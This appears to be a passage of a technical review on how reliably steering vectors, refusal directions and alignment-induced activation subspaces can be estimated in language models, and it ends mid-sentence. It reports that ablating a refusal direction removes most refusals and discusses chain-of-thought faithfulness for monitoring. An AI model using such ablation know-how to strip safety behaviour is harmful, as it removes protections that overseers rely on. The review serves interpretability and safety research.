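An appendix table in Braun's thesis lists the mean and spread of the similarity between vectors for each dataset and prompt format. In the original format, the values range from 0.91 ± 0.07 for the second most steerable dataset to 0.19 ± 0.65 for one of the least steerable. Cosines between unrelated directions in D dimensions vary by about 1/√D, so a spread of 0.65 corresponds to only two or three dimensions and is far too wide for noise that covers many.

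The answer letters are a likely source of disagreement between estimates. Panickssery and colleagues had observed that activations in this format separate by letter. Because the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, each difference contains the behaviour plus or minus a letter component, which cancels in the average only if the two cases are equally common. If the letter component is perpendicular to the behaviour component and three times as long, a sample of ten pairs with seven As and three Bs retains 0.4 of it. This remainder is 1.2 times as long as the behaviour component and turns the estimate 50 degrees away from the behaviour. A sample with three As and seven Bs turns it 50 degrees the other way, so the two estimates have a cosine of −0.18. Two samples with the same imbalance would give identical estimates.

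If this explanation is right, an analyst can remove much of the noise without collecting more data by choosing equal numbers of A and B pairs. Where the answers are also "Yes" or "No", all four combinations need equal numbers. Randomisation balances them only on average, so a sample of ten or twenty pairs can still be badly unbalanced.

### Directional agreement as a predictor of steering success

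Braun and colleagues measured directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each pair's activation difference. Steering vectors from datasets with higher agreement converged faster, had larger effects and moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on fewer questions.

Sampling theory predicts the faster convergence, because the noise ratio t determines both the average cosine and the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy. The link with steering success does not follow from this argument.

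That link may arise because noisy datasets give inaccurate vectors, but the errors are too small to explain why steering fails on up to half the questions in some datasets. With the 250 pairs Braun used, the vector's cosine with the true direction is about 0.97 at t = 15 and 0.95 at t = 24, so more pairs would probably not help much.

The other reason, which Braun favours, is that no single vector describes the behaviour well. Im and Li proved that the mean difference is the best constant shift from negative to positive examples, but it may still fit poorly. It accounts for a share 1/(1 + t) of the average squared difference, which is a quarter at t = 3 and about 6 per cent at t = 15. A steering vector applies the same shift to every question. If the questions need different shifts, it will move some of them the wrong way, even if the analyst has estimated it precisely.

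Braun found that directional agreement had a statistically significant rank correlation with all three of his measures of success: steerability, average effect, and the share of questions moved the wrong way. We can also calculate from his appendix table that stability in the original format has a rank correlation of about 0.74 with steerability across the 36 datasets. But the datasets ranked 29th and 32nd for steerability have stability figures of 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as the top five.

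Vector length explains part of the relationship with effect size. When individual differences point in many directions, they cancel and their average is short, and a shorter vector pushes the model less at the same strength setting. Individual differences have roughly similar lengths across datasets, so length ratios of 2 and 4 mean that the least steerable datasets have vectors at most about half as long as those of the most steerable. The share of questions moved the wrong way is better evidence, since strengthening a small push should not reverse its direction.

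Braun also projected the activations onto the steering direction and measured how far apart the positive and negative examples lay relative to their scatter. Better separation predicted better steering. He repeated this with directions from two trained classifiers, and these directions separated the examples almost completely even in datasets where steering worked poorly. That result is less informative because he had trained the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations that he projected. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 points perfectly even if their labels are random.

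Directional agreement also correlates with steerability in newer models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, the correlation ranged from 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 4B. With the models pooled, it was 0.68 controlling for layer and 0.65 controlling for dataset.

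A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.82. It divides the squared length of the mean difference by the summed variances of the positive and negative activations, so it is the inverse of the noise ratio for unpaired prompts. For matched pairs it overstates the noise, because it includes variation between questions that cancels within each pair. The ratio also grows with the length of the vector, but length probably doesn't fully explain its correlation with steerability. On the persona datasets, the ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in every model except Qwen 3 4B.

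Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the ratio predicts steering success because it reflects how accurately the vector recovers the true direction. In simulated data with a known direction, the ratio's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.91. Sampling theory would explain much of that correlation. If the background features are independent across examples, the simulation's settings imply noise ratios from over 100 to tens of thousands. With 400 pairs, the expected cosine to the true direction then ranges from below 0.1 to about 0.85. Braun's vectors were much more accurate than that, so something else probably limits steering in Llama 2.

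*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in open-ended text and found a correlation of −0.045 between the size of the separation and the strength of the resulting trait. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the paper measured only the size of the separation. It did not compare it to the scatter of individual examples or check whether those examples pointed in the same direction. The separation also shrank as examples were added. Sampling error would produce this shrinkage, because the expected squared length of a mean difference estimated from n examples is ‖μ‖²(1 + t/n), which falls as n grows.

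### Seven prompt formats for the same questions

Braun and colleagues next varied the prompts used to compute the vectors. They tested seven formats, covering every combination of one or more of three additions: the answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They used 250 pairs to compute a vector for each dataset and format, then tested every vector on 500 questions in one standard format.

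Steering vectors built from the same questions in different prompt formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The three formats that combined an appended answer letter with instructions, examples or both produced the most similar vectors, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.86. Cosines among the three formats without an appended letter were only 0.32 to 0.44. Braun and colleagues suggest that vectors with and without the letter differ because the model is choosing an answer when the letter is absent and continuing after one when it is present. This does not explain the low similarity among the three formats without a letter, which all use activations from just before the answer.

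Sampling error cannot explain these gaps either. Even if both formats had a noise ratio of 24, vectors from 250 pairs would have a noise ceiling of 0.91. Some formats are much less noisy. With an instruction and no appended letter, the similarities in the appendix table are between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 36 datasets. The dataset with a similarity of 0.19 in the original format has a similarity of 0.99 in this one.

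This extra stability did not improve steering. No format clearly outperformed the others, and vectors from each shifted the model in the wrong direction on between 29 and 43 per cent of questions. Stability no longer predicts steering success in the instruction format, where vectors for the twelve least steerable datasets are on average at least as stable as those for the twelve most steerable.

In Braun's thesis, every pair in a dataset uses the same two instructions, one encouraging the behaviour and one discouraging it. Their wording contributes almost the same activation difference each time, which is why the average settles within about ten pairs. Resampling the questions never changes the instructions, so even with 250 questions, the high similarity doesn't show how much the vector would change if another researcher wrote the instructions.

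### Why different vectors steer about equally well

Perhaps the vectors share a component that affects behaviour, and the rest of each vector is specific to its prompt format and has no effect. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.07, the shared component could be only about a quarter of each vector's length (7 per cent of its squared length), assuming it makes up the same share of both and the remainders are perpendicular. It could still steer the model if the vectors were long enough.

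However, at least some of the format-specific parts must also affect the answers, because Braun found that different formats often affect the same questions differently. The effects of many pairs of formats had correlations above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed. There, the format made up of just five examples had negative correlations with several others.

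Another possibility is that several distinct directions can produce the behaviour, which has also been studied formally as a question of identifiability. Braun similarly interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of the same non-linear representation. If so, two prompt formats could help with different questions yet have similar average effects. This doesn't explain why the same datasets are easy to steer in every format, unless the answers in those datasets are easier to shift with any of these directions.

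The test may also be too coarse to tell the vectors apart. It measures the difference between two answer scores at one token position, and many changes to the activations could shift that number without changing the behaviour more broadly. Hao and colleagues found that vectors which worked on held-out multiple-choice questions made no obvious difference on new questions resembling real use, including open-ended ones. In Gemma-2, different refusal directions had similar effects on how often the model refused, but the refusals were worded differently.

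The question-level results are evidence against inert components being the full explanation, but they don't distinguish between the other two explanations. A more direct test would remove from one format's vector what it shares with another's, steer with the remainder, and compare the model's free-form answers with those produced by random vectors of the same length. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Bhattarai and Alhanai repeated the seven-format comparison, so its results come from a single layer of Llama 2.

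## Counting the dimensions that alignment training changes

The refusal directions and steering vectors discussed so far are single directions, but an analyst who wants a safety subspace has to decide how many dimensions it has. One approach is to measure how alignment training changed a model's activations, then count the directions needed to describe the change. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Yuki Nakamura did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B by comparing each base model with its instruction-tuned version, the "aligned" model.

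### Four matrices and the chat-template confound

Nakamura ran both models in each pair on 200 harmful requests and 200 benign factual questions, and recorded the activation at the last prompt token in every layer. Subtracting the base model's activation from the aligned model's gives one difference per prompt. The differences for the 200 harmful requests form a matrix, and its effective rank is the number of singular vectors needed to capture 95 per cent of its total squared length.

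The matrix mixes the effects of training and formatting if the aligned model receives each request inside its chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, while the base model receives raw text. To separate these effects, Nakamura ran both models on both formats and built four matrices. The table gives their approximate effective ranks, averaged over layers.

| Matrix | Calculation for each harmful request | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
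|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | aligned model with template − base model on raw text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-matched | aligned model with template − base model with template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within-aligned | aligned model with template − aligned model on raw text | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | template-matched difference − its average over the benign prompts | 41 | 43 | 59 |

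Giving both models the same template cuts the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. In the within-aligned matrix, adding the template to a single model produces ranks of 40 to 60 without any training, which supports the idea that formatting inflates the naive rank. One likely reason is that raw requests end in different words, whereas a template usually ends every prompt with the same tokens, so subtracting one format from the other adds variation that depends on the request's last word.

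### Recovering the refusal direction

Matching the templates did not bring the leading singular vector closer to the refusal direction. Nakamura computed that direction from the aligned model, as Arditi and colleagues did. Its absolute cosine with the leading singular vector, averaged over layers, was between 0.18 and 0.39 for both the naive and the template-matched matrices. With the difference-in-differences matrix, the average cosine rose to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

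Nakamura's explanation is that much of the change appears on every prompt, harmful or not, and this common shift dominates the template-matched matrix. Subtracting the average change on benign prompts removes the shift.

Some of the improvement follows from the algebra, however. The average row of the difference-in-differences matrix is

r(aligned) − r(base)

where r is each model's difference in means between harmful and benign prompts. The first term is the refusal direction itself, computed from the same prompts. If the base model did not separate harmful from benign prompts at all, the average row would be exactly the refusal direction. A high cosine therefore confirms that the subtraction removed the common shift, but it is not independent evidence about what alignment training does. The lower value in Qwen could mean that its base model already separates the two kinds of prompt, or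 that the leading singular vector differs from the average row.

### How the rank depends on conventions

Even for the template-matched matrix, the count depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the model.

| Convention | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent, uncentred | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| 95 per cent, centred | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| 80 per cent, uncentred, middle layers | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

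The average shift explains most of these differences. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, one direction accounts for at least 80 per cent of the total squared length, and Nakamura identifies it as the mean. Reaching 95 per cent of the total then requires capturing at most three quarters of the variation around the mean, since (0.95 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.75. If the mean accounted for 90 per cent, capturing half of the variation would be enough. Subtracting the mean first leaves only the variation, and capturing 95 per cent of that takes many more components.

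An uncentred rank can therefore fall because the mean shift grew, even if the variation around it stayed the same. This may be part of why matching the templates lowered the rank. Comparing centred ranks would show whether it was, but Nakamura gives them only for the template-matched matrix. The same effect probably explains why the difference-in-differences matrix has a high rank, since subtracting the benign average removes much of the mean. The matrix that best recovers the refusal direction thus has a higher rank than the naive one in Gemma and Qwen.

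Averaging over layers hides further variation. In Qwen, the uncentred rank is 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24.

Other papers define rank differently. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses the stable rank, or effective dimension of the uncentred data, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If one direction holds at least 80 per cent of that sum, the stable rank is at most 1.25. The middle layers of Llama therefore have a stable rank close to 1, although their effective rank is well above 10.

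Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, counted dimensions in yet another way. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They fitted the map Wx + b that best predicts each activation after fine-tuning from the activation x before it, and counted the components of W − I needed to reach a given variance threshold. With supervised fine-tuning, this count, called the effective rank, was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold they tried, peaked around layer 20, and returned to 1 at the last layer. With a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the effective rank kept rising until the last layer.

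These ranks are not comparable with Nakamura's. The constant b can absorb a shift common to all prompts, and the singular values of W − I measure how strongly the change depends on each input direction, even if activations rarely vary along it. Pan and colleagues also started from an already instruction-tuned model, so they measured a smaller change.

### Whether 200 prompts are enough to measure the rank

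A matrix with 200 rows cannot have a rank above 200. To check whether this limit affected the results, Nakamura recomputed the template-matched rank with fewer prompts at one middle layer in each of two models.

| Model | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Gemma, layer 21 | 12 | 22 | 24 |

Nakamura concludes that the rank is "signal-driven, not sample-bound", because it levels off and stays below a quarter of the number of prompts. The levelling off supports this conclusion, since the rank would keep growing in proportion to the number of prompts if the variation around the mean were spread evenly over thousands of dimensions. But each size has only one reported value, so the sweep doesn't show how much the rank would vary between different sets of 100 prompts. A rank well below the number of prompts can also still be much too low.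 At 50 prompts, the estimate was far below the limit of 50 but only about half its final value.

The sweep also covers only the uncentred rank, which the mean shift keeps small. The centred ranks of 76 to 80 are much closer to their limit of 199, and nobody has checked whether they level off.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show how large this kind of bias can be. They study the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Suppose n activation vectors have mean zero and the same squared length L. The participation ratio of the sample is then (nL)² divided by the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of vectors. Each vector's pairing with itself contributes L². Each of the n(n − 1) other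 pairings contributes L²/γ on average, where γ is the true participation ratio. Dividing gives

1/measured ≈ 1/n + 1/γ

so a true value of 128 would appear as 36 with 50 prompts, 56 with 100 and 78 with 200. The full law has another term for recordings that include only some of the coordinates, which is common in neuroscience but unnecessary when an analyst has a model's complete activations.

A count based on 95 per cent of the variance does not follow this law exactly, but the example shows that the true value could be much larger than a centred rank of about 78 from 200 prompts. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out products in which the same vector appears more than once. They report that the corrected estimate does not depend on sample size, including for language model activations.

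### Why the bootstrap gives ranks that are too low

Nakamura also estimated the uncertainty from 200 bootstrap resamples of the 200 prompts. The ranks varied little between resamples, with a standard deviation of about 1 or less at most layers. Yet at eight of the nine layers reported, the rank from the full sample lies outside the bootstrap's 95 per cent range.

| Model | Layer | Full sample | Bootstrap mean | Bootstrap 95 per cent range |
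|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 14 | 19 | 15.4 | 14–17 |
| Llama | 16 | 17 | 14.5 | 13–16 |
| Llama | 18 | 13 | 11.5 | 11–12 |
| Gemma | 19 | 27 | 21.7 | 20–23 |
| Gemma | 21 | 24 | 19.4 | 18–21 |
| Gemma | 23 | 23 | 18.6 | 17–20 |
| Qwen | 13 | 5 | 5.0 | 5–6 |
| Qwen | 18 | 19 | 15.7 | 15–17 |
| Qwen | 24 | 49 | 35.9 | 34–38 |

Drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and omits others, so a resample of 200 contains only about 127 distinct prompts on average. A repeated prompt only adds length along directions already present, so the rank falls. Nakamura notes this bias but still treats the narrow ranges as a sign of stability. The ranges show only that the biased estimate is repeatable, and they are not confidence intervals for the rank.

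For the participation ratio, a resample behaves like an ordinary sample half its size. A prompt that appears three times in a resample produces nine pairings of identical vectors. On average there are about 2n such pairings instead of n, so the first term in the formula doubles from 1/n to 2/n. The results roughly match this in the two layers that also have a sample sweep, where the bootstrap means are 14.5 in Llama and 19.4 in Gemma, compared with 16 and 22 from 100 distinct prompts.

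The gap between the bootstrap and the full sample therefore suggests how much the rank grew when the sample doubled. At layer 24 of Qwen, the increase from 36 to 49 suggests that the rank was still rising steeply at 200 prompts. Nakamura's sweep did not include Qwen. A better check is to draw many random subsets without replacement at several sizes, which avoids repeated prompts and also shows the variation between subsets.

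### Low rank, safety and behaviour

Dividing the rank by the number of coordinates makes any result look small. With 200 prompts and 3,584 coordinates, the ratio cannot exceed 0.056. Nakamura also found low ranks for matrices built from concepts unrelated to safety (English versus French, and questions versus statements). These matrices had effective ranks of about 31 to 37 in Llama and Gemma, 1.9 to 2.7 times those for harmful requests. Low rank is therefore not specific to safety, as Nakamura acknowledges.

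The order of the singular vectors also does not indicate which ones matter for behaviour. In Llama, removing the leading direction lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 97 to 84 per cent, while removing only the second direction gave a rate of 99 per cent. In Gemma, removing the leading direction alone eliminated nearly all refusals. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for 15 key phrases, so incoherent text would count as non-refusal. A check with a language-model judge covered only Llama.

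Nakamura trained a small test network to follow a safety rule and used a regulariser to spread the effect of training over more dimensions. Two versions had the same effective rank, about 40 per cent of the network's 128 dimensions. But when the 40 leading directions were removed, one version still followed the rule every time and the other followed it only 10 per cent of the time.

### Rules for choosing the rank

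A fixed share of the variance is an arbitrary cut-off. Statisticians have developed rules that instead compare each component with what noise alone would produce.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, consider a low-rank matrix plus noise that is independent and has the same standard deviation σ in every entry. For an n × n matrix, the cut-off that minimises the squared error of the reconstructed matrix is

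(4/√3) √n σ ≈ 2.309 √n σ

If the noise level σ is unknown, the cut-off for a square matrix is 2.858 times the median singular value. The multiplier changes with the matrix's shape. For 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the cut-off is about 96σ, or roughly 1.52 times the median if σ is unknown.

Noise alone would produce singular values up to only about 78σ in this case. The cut-off is higher because the singular vectors of a component just above the noise are so inaccurate that including it makes the reconstruction worse. In the spiked covariance model, a singular value of 96σ corresponds to an excess variance of about 24, at which the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the true one. PCA begins to detect a direction at an excess variance of only 4.5, so the rule discards some real components that cannot be estimated well from 200 prompts.

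However, real activations have uneven variance, so ordinary variation in topic or wording can produce singular values far above the median, and the rule would keep those components as signal.

Parallel analysis is meant to account for uneven variance by building a reference from the data. The analyst shuffles each coordinate's values across prompts, independently of the other coordinates, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates. After many shuffles, the analyst keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the corresponding shuffled eigenvalues.

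Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, shows that the count depends on the choice of coordinates. If the data vary only along the first coordinate axis, with variance 1, shuffling leaves that variance unchanged, so the real component does not exceed the reference and the count is zero. Rotating the data by 45 degrees gives two perfectly correlated coordinates, each with variance 1/2. Shuffling breaks the correlation, so the largest reference eigenvalue drops to little more than 1/2 in a large sample, and the count becomes one even though the shape of the data has not changed.

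Rotating a model's activations together with its weights does not change its behaviour. Karasan applied such rotations to five models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and counted components in the activations of retrieved documents. With centring as the only preprocessing, the spectrum stayed the same under rotation, but 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed. In a control that kept the original coordinates and changed only the random shuffles, 74 of 1,200 counts changed.

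The changes were usually small. In the main experiment, which also rescaled each coordinate to unit variance, the median change was 2 components, compared with a typical count of about 39. That may not matter for a rough estimate of the dimension. But the counts fed into a score used to decide whether a document contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and in the median comparison the rotation changed 26 per cent of those decisions.

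Karasan also proves that more careful shuffling cannot solve the problem. No reference built only from the data matrix can preserve every coordinate's distribution, treat all rotations alike, and remove the correlations at the same time. The proof does not rule out references based on other data. For example, activation changes on benign prompts could serve as a reference for the changes on harmful requests. Rotations do not affect variance shares or the Gavish–Donoho cut-off, because both depend only on the singular values.

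### Refusal wording in the training data

Part of the low rank may come from the repetitive wording of refusals. Labunets studied OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with published training data, and measured its activations on harmful prompts after subtracting the benign mean. The stable rank of these centered activations was about 1 to 3. If the leading direction is the mean shift and the activations vary little along it, the stable rank is approximately 1 + t, where t is the noise ratio computed from the harmful prompts alone. In that case, a low stable rank also means that a difference in means can be estimated from few prompts.

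Labunets proposed that training on refusals with the same opening word pushes activations in one common direction. Labunets tested this on only one model, with a billion parameters, by fine-tuning versions of it to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and the versions were compared when each first refused at least 60 per cent of the time. More varied openings raised the stable rank and reduced the effect of removing a single refusal direction. A weaker mean shift would also raise the stable rank, so the rise does not necessarily mean that refusal gained dimensions. In either case, a direction estimated from a fixed number of prompts would be less accurate if the noise ratio rose.

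Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found a related effect in gradients. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ten leading directions held 29 per cent of the gradients' squared length for benign prompts paired with helpful answers, 57 per cent for the same prompts paired with refusals, and 78 per cent for harmful prompts paired with refusals. The share therefore depends on the prompts as well as the wording of the responses. Centring the gradients lowered the three figures to 24, 32 and 59 per cent, which suggests that refusal wording mostly adds a shared average gradient.

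### When stable behaviour does not mean a stable subspace

Chen and colleagues use these gradients to reduce over-refusal. They compute a ten-dimensional subspace from the gradients on 200 harmful prompts, then remove that subspace from the training updates for harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. A second component of the training pushes apart the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Performance barely changed when they varied the number of harmful prompts or, within a broad range, the rank of the subspace. When they took the harmful prompts from two other datasets, compliance with harmless requests changed by less than 2 percentage points on each of five benchmarks. They conclude that the method captures "an intrinsic, stable refusal structure".

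The stable behaviour is weak evidence that the subspace is stable. Leaving out the projection entirely, while keeping the other component, lowered compliance in Llama-2-7B by only 2 to 8 points, so switching to a different subspace could easily have an effect too small to notice. Chen and colleagues found such a small effect in a version without the other component, where replacing the ten-dimensional subspace with a single direction, the average gradient, lowered compliance by only 1 to 2 points.

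Their subspace also consists of directions for adjusting the model's weights, so even a precise estimate would not show that a subspace of activations is stable. Computing the principal angles between gradient subspaces from separate sets of harmful prompts would test their claim directly.

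## Chain-of-thought faithfulness vectors taken from different layers

Most of the comparisons so far used directions from the same layer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) chose a separate layer for each vector, so two of their vectors can differ because of the prompts, the layer or both.

### The task and the vectors

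Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it includes what determined the answer, which matters when people read it to monitor the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested faithfulness with multiple-choice questions that contained a cue pointing to a wrong option. The four cues were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of XML metadata, code from an answer-checking function, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. This is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a model can mention a cue that had no effect on its answer.

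The models were Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Nguyen and colleagues built steering vectors for all four cues on GPQA, but only for the Stanford cue on the other two datasets. Each main vector was the difference in means between responses that mentioned the cue and those that did not. On GPQA, each of these groups contained 41 to 242 responses.

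They trained a linear classifier at every layer to predict whether the response would mention the cue, and chose the layer whose classifier had the highest AUROC on the test set. Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma-3 12B, where the Stanford vectors raised the rate by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

### Agreement at the selected layers and at a common layer

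In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four cues had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, although they came from layers 12 to 41. The vector for the fourth cue, the answer-checking code, came from layer 7 and aligned with none of them. An appendix also compares the four cues using vectors rebuilt at layer 24.

| Pair of cues | Selected layers | Cosine at selected layers | Cosine of vectors rebuilt at layer 24 |
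|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, XML | 15, 12 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Stanford, unauthorised access | 15, 41 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| XML, unauthorised access | 12, 41 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Stanford, checking code | 15, 7 | −0.15 | 0.87 |
| XML, checking code | 12, 7 | −0.20 | 0.94 |
| Unauthorised access, checking code | 41, 7 | −0.13 | 0.91 |

The average cosine rises from 0.25 to 0.88. In Gemma-3 4B it rises from −0.09 to 0.88, and the rebuilt vectors in Qwen-3.5 9B average 0.71. However, besides changing the layer, Nguyen and colleagues made the rebuilt vectors from templated responses that either mentioned or ignored the cue, instead of from the models' own reasoning. Templates with similar wording would produce similar vectors for every cue, much as fixed instructions made Braun's steering vectors look stable.

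Comparing the two construction methods at a single layer gives a rough idea of how much the templates contributed. For the Stanford cue at layer 15 of Gemma-3 12B, the templated vector had a cosine of 0.80 with the one from real responses. If the same were true for every cue at layer 24, and the differences between the two kinds of vector were unrelated across cues, vectors from real responses would agree at about 0.80² × 0.88, or 0.56. By this estimate, moving to a common layer accounts for about half of the rise and the change of method for the rest. The same estimate isn't possible for the smaller models, because their two kinds of vector had cosines of only 0.26 and −0.01.

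For the Stanford cue in Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from GPQA, MMLU and all three datasets pooled had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.91. Of these, only the cosine of 0.78 between GPQA and MMLU compares separate data, because the pooled vector includes questions from both. The BBH vector, taken from layer 3, had cosines of at most 0.17 with the others, even with the pooled vector. Nguyen and colleagues did not rebuild these vectors at a common layer, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the dataset rather than the layer.

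The BBH vector nevertheless increased mentions of the cue on MMLU. One possible reason is that the layers after layer 3, where the vector was added, turn it into something close to the MMLU vector by layer 10. Adding the BBH vector and measuring the resulting change at layer 10 would test this. Another possible reason is that many different vectors have this effect. Nguyen and colleagues used optimisation to find two vectors that were almost perpendicular to the differences in means, yet steered about as well. The experiments did not include random vectors, which would show whether any vector of that size has the same effect.

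### How a direction changes between layers

Cosines between layers are well defined because all layers add to the same residual stream. But a low cosine does not necessarily mean that either estimate is poor. If r is the difference in means at layer l, then

r(l + 1) = r(l) + w(l)

where w(l) is the difference in means of what the next layer adds. Suppose each of eight layers adds a component as long as the original direction and perpendicular to everything before it. The first and last directions then have a cosine of 1/√9, or 0.33, even with unlimited prompts.

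A high cosine similarity between directions from neighbouring layers is also weak evidence that either direction is estimated precisely. Both usually come from the same prompts, and the residual stream carries sampling error from one layer into the next. Even the difference in activations between two random groups of harmless prompts would look fairly stable across neighbouring layers.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared how much concept directions change across layers with how much they vary from sampling error. It covered 29 models and 17 concepts, including sentiment and deception, with about 250 pairs per concept. For each concept, Henry divided the network into segments around the layers where positive and negative examples were best separated. Directions from the start and end of a segment had a mean cosine similarity of 0.285. In seven models, directions estimated from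 two halves of the pairs at the same layer had a mean cosine similarity of 0.970.

Henry measured split-half agreement where separation was greatest, and agreement may be lower at the start of a segment. But if errors are independent and the direction at the end is reliable, agreement at the start would have to be only about 0.04 for sampling error alone to explain the 0.285. A real change of direction is therefore much more likely. The exact value of 0.285 is less informative because it depends on how finely the method divides the network.

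Sampling error is too large to ignore in Gemma-2-2B, where the split-half agreement was 0.760. This implies a noise ratio of about 40, compared with about 4 in the other seven models.

How quickly directions change across layers also differs between models and methods. In an informal replication of the refusal experiments, directions from about layer 14 onwards were similar to each other in Qwen-1.8B-Chat, whereas in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only directions from nearby layers were similar. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), directions for risk-taking in four models had a cosine of about 0.5 with the corresponding directions two layers away, and near chance eight layers away. The one exception kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even 14 to 16 layers away.

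Compared with those results, the cosine of 0.82 between layers 15 and 41 of Gemma-3 12B is surprisingly high. The faithfulness vectors and the exception found by Kocielnik and colleagues both came from activations averaged over the model's responses, so averaging over many tokens may produce directions that persist across more layers. A few very large coordinates could also produce a high cosine. A large coordinate with opposite signs in two vectors could explain the puzzling cosine of −0.84 between two cue vectors from layers 33 and 15 of Gemma-3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how much of each vector's length lay in its largest coordinates.

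### A bound on the drift from one layer to the next

*Spectral Principal Paths* (Tian, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses Wedin's theorem to bound how far a direction can turn between neighbouring layers. The direction at each layer is the leading right singular vector of the stacked activation differences. The theorem applies because both layers' differences come from the same prompt pairs.

Their argument treats each layer as approximately linear. The layer's effect on a pair consists of an average effect, shared by all pairs, and a deviation specific to that pair. The average effect turns the leading direction by an angle whose sine is δ. The deviations and the nonlinear remainder form the perturbation in Wedin's theorem. This gives

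sin(angle) ≤ σ₁(δ + √η + √ζ) / (σ₁′ − σ₂′)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value at the first layer, σ₁′ and σ₂′ are the two largest at the next, η measures the deviations and ζ measures the nonlinear remainder. As defined in the paper, η is in squared units of activation, so it has to be rescaled before it can be added to the other terms.

The bound is useful only if σ₁ is much larger than σ₂, the deviations point in many different directions, and the nonlinear remainder is small. The measurements support the first two assumptions only weakly. In four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, the average ratio of σ₁ to σ₂ was between 1.59 and 1.83 on prompts with varied contexts. At a ratio of 1.8, the bound guarantees nothing once the three terms in brackets add up to 0.44, assuming σ₁ is about the same at both layers. The deviations were on average 2.7 to 2.9 times as long as their typical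 component along the strongest direction. If their lengths are similar, their effective dimension is only about eight, whereas the random model that Tian and colleagues use to justify a small η spreads the deviations evenly over all coordinates.

They also calculate that a vector turning 5.7 degrees at each of 32 layers would turn at most about 182 degrees in total, but only about 32 degrees if the turns are in independent directions. They call the 32-degree figure consistent with the stability they observed. But the measured cosines between neighbouring layers averaged 0.79 to 0.88, which corresponds to a turn of 28 to 38 degrees at a single layer.

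If the direction turns independently at each layer, the cosines multiply. A cosine of 0.85 per layer becomes 0.27 after eight layers and less than 0.01 after 32. The 0.5 that Kocielnik and colleagues found over two layers would become 0.06 over eight, which fits their observation that similarity had nearly disappeared by then. Some stretches of layers are more stable than these averages, since most neighbouring layers had a cosine above 0.85. The average cosine between neighbouring layers also depends on the prompts, and fell by 0.06 to 0.09 when Tian and colleagues added nearly the same long prefix to every prompt.

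### Selection error from choosing the layer and token

If analysts use data to choose the layer and token position, a new sample of prompts can lead to a different choice. Suppose 20 candidate directions each work on 80 per cent of new prompts, and an analyst tests them all on the same 32 validation prompts. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will score about 92 per cent on average, by luck. On a fresh sample, that candidate has a one in 20 chance of scoring highest again.

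Suppose also that two estimates of the same candidate agree at 0.95, while estimates of different candidates agree at 0.30. Resampling the prompts with the winning layer and token fixed would give an agreement of 0.95. Repeating the whole procedure, including the selection, would give an average of

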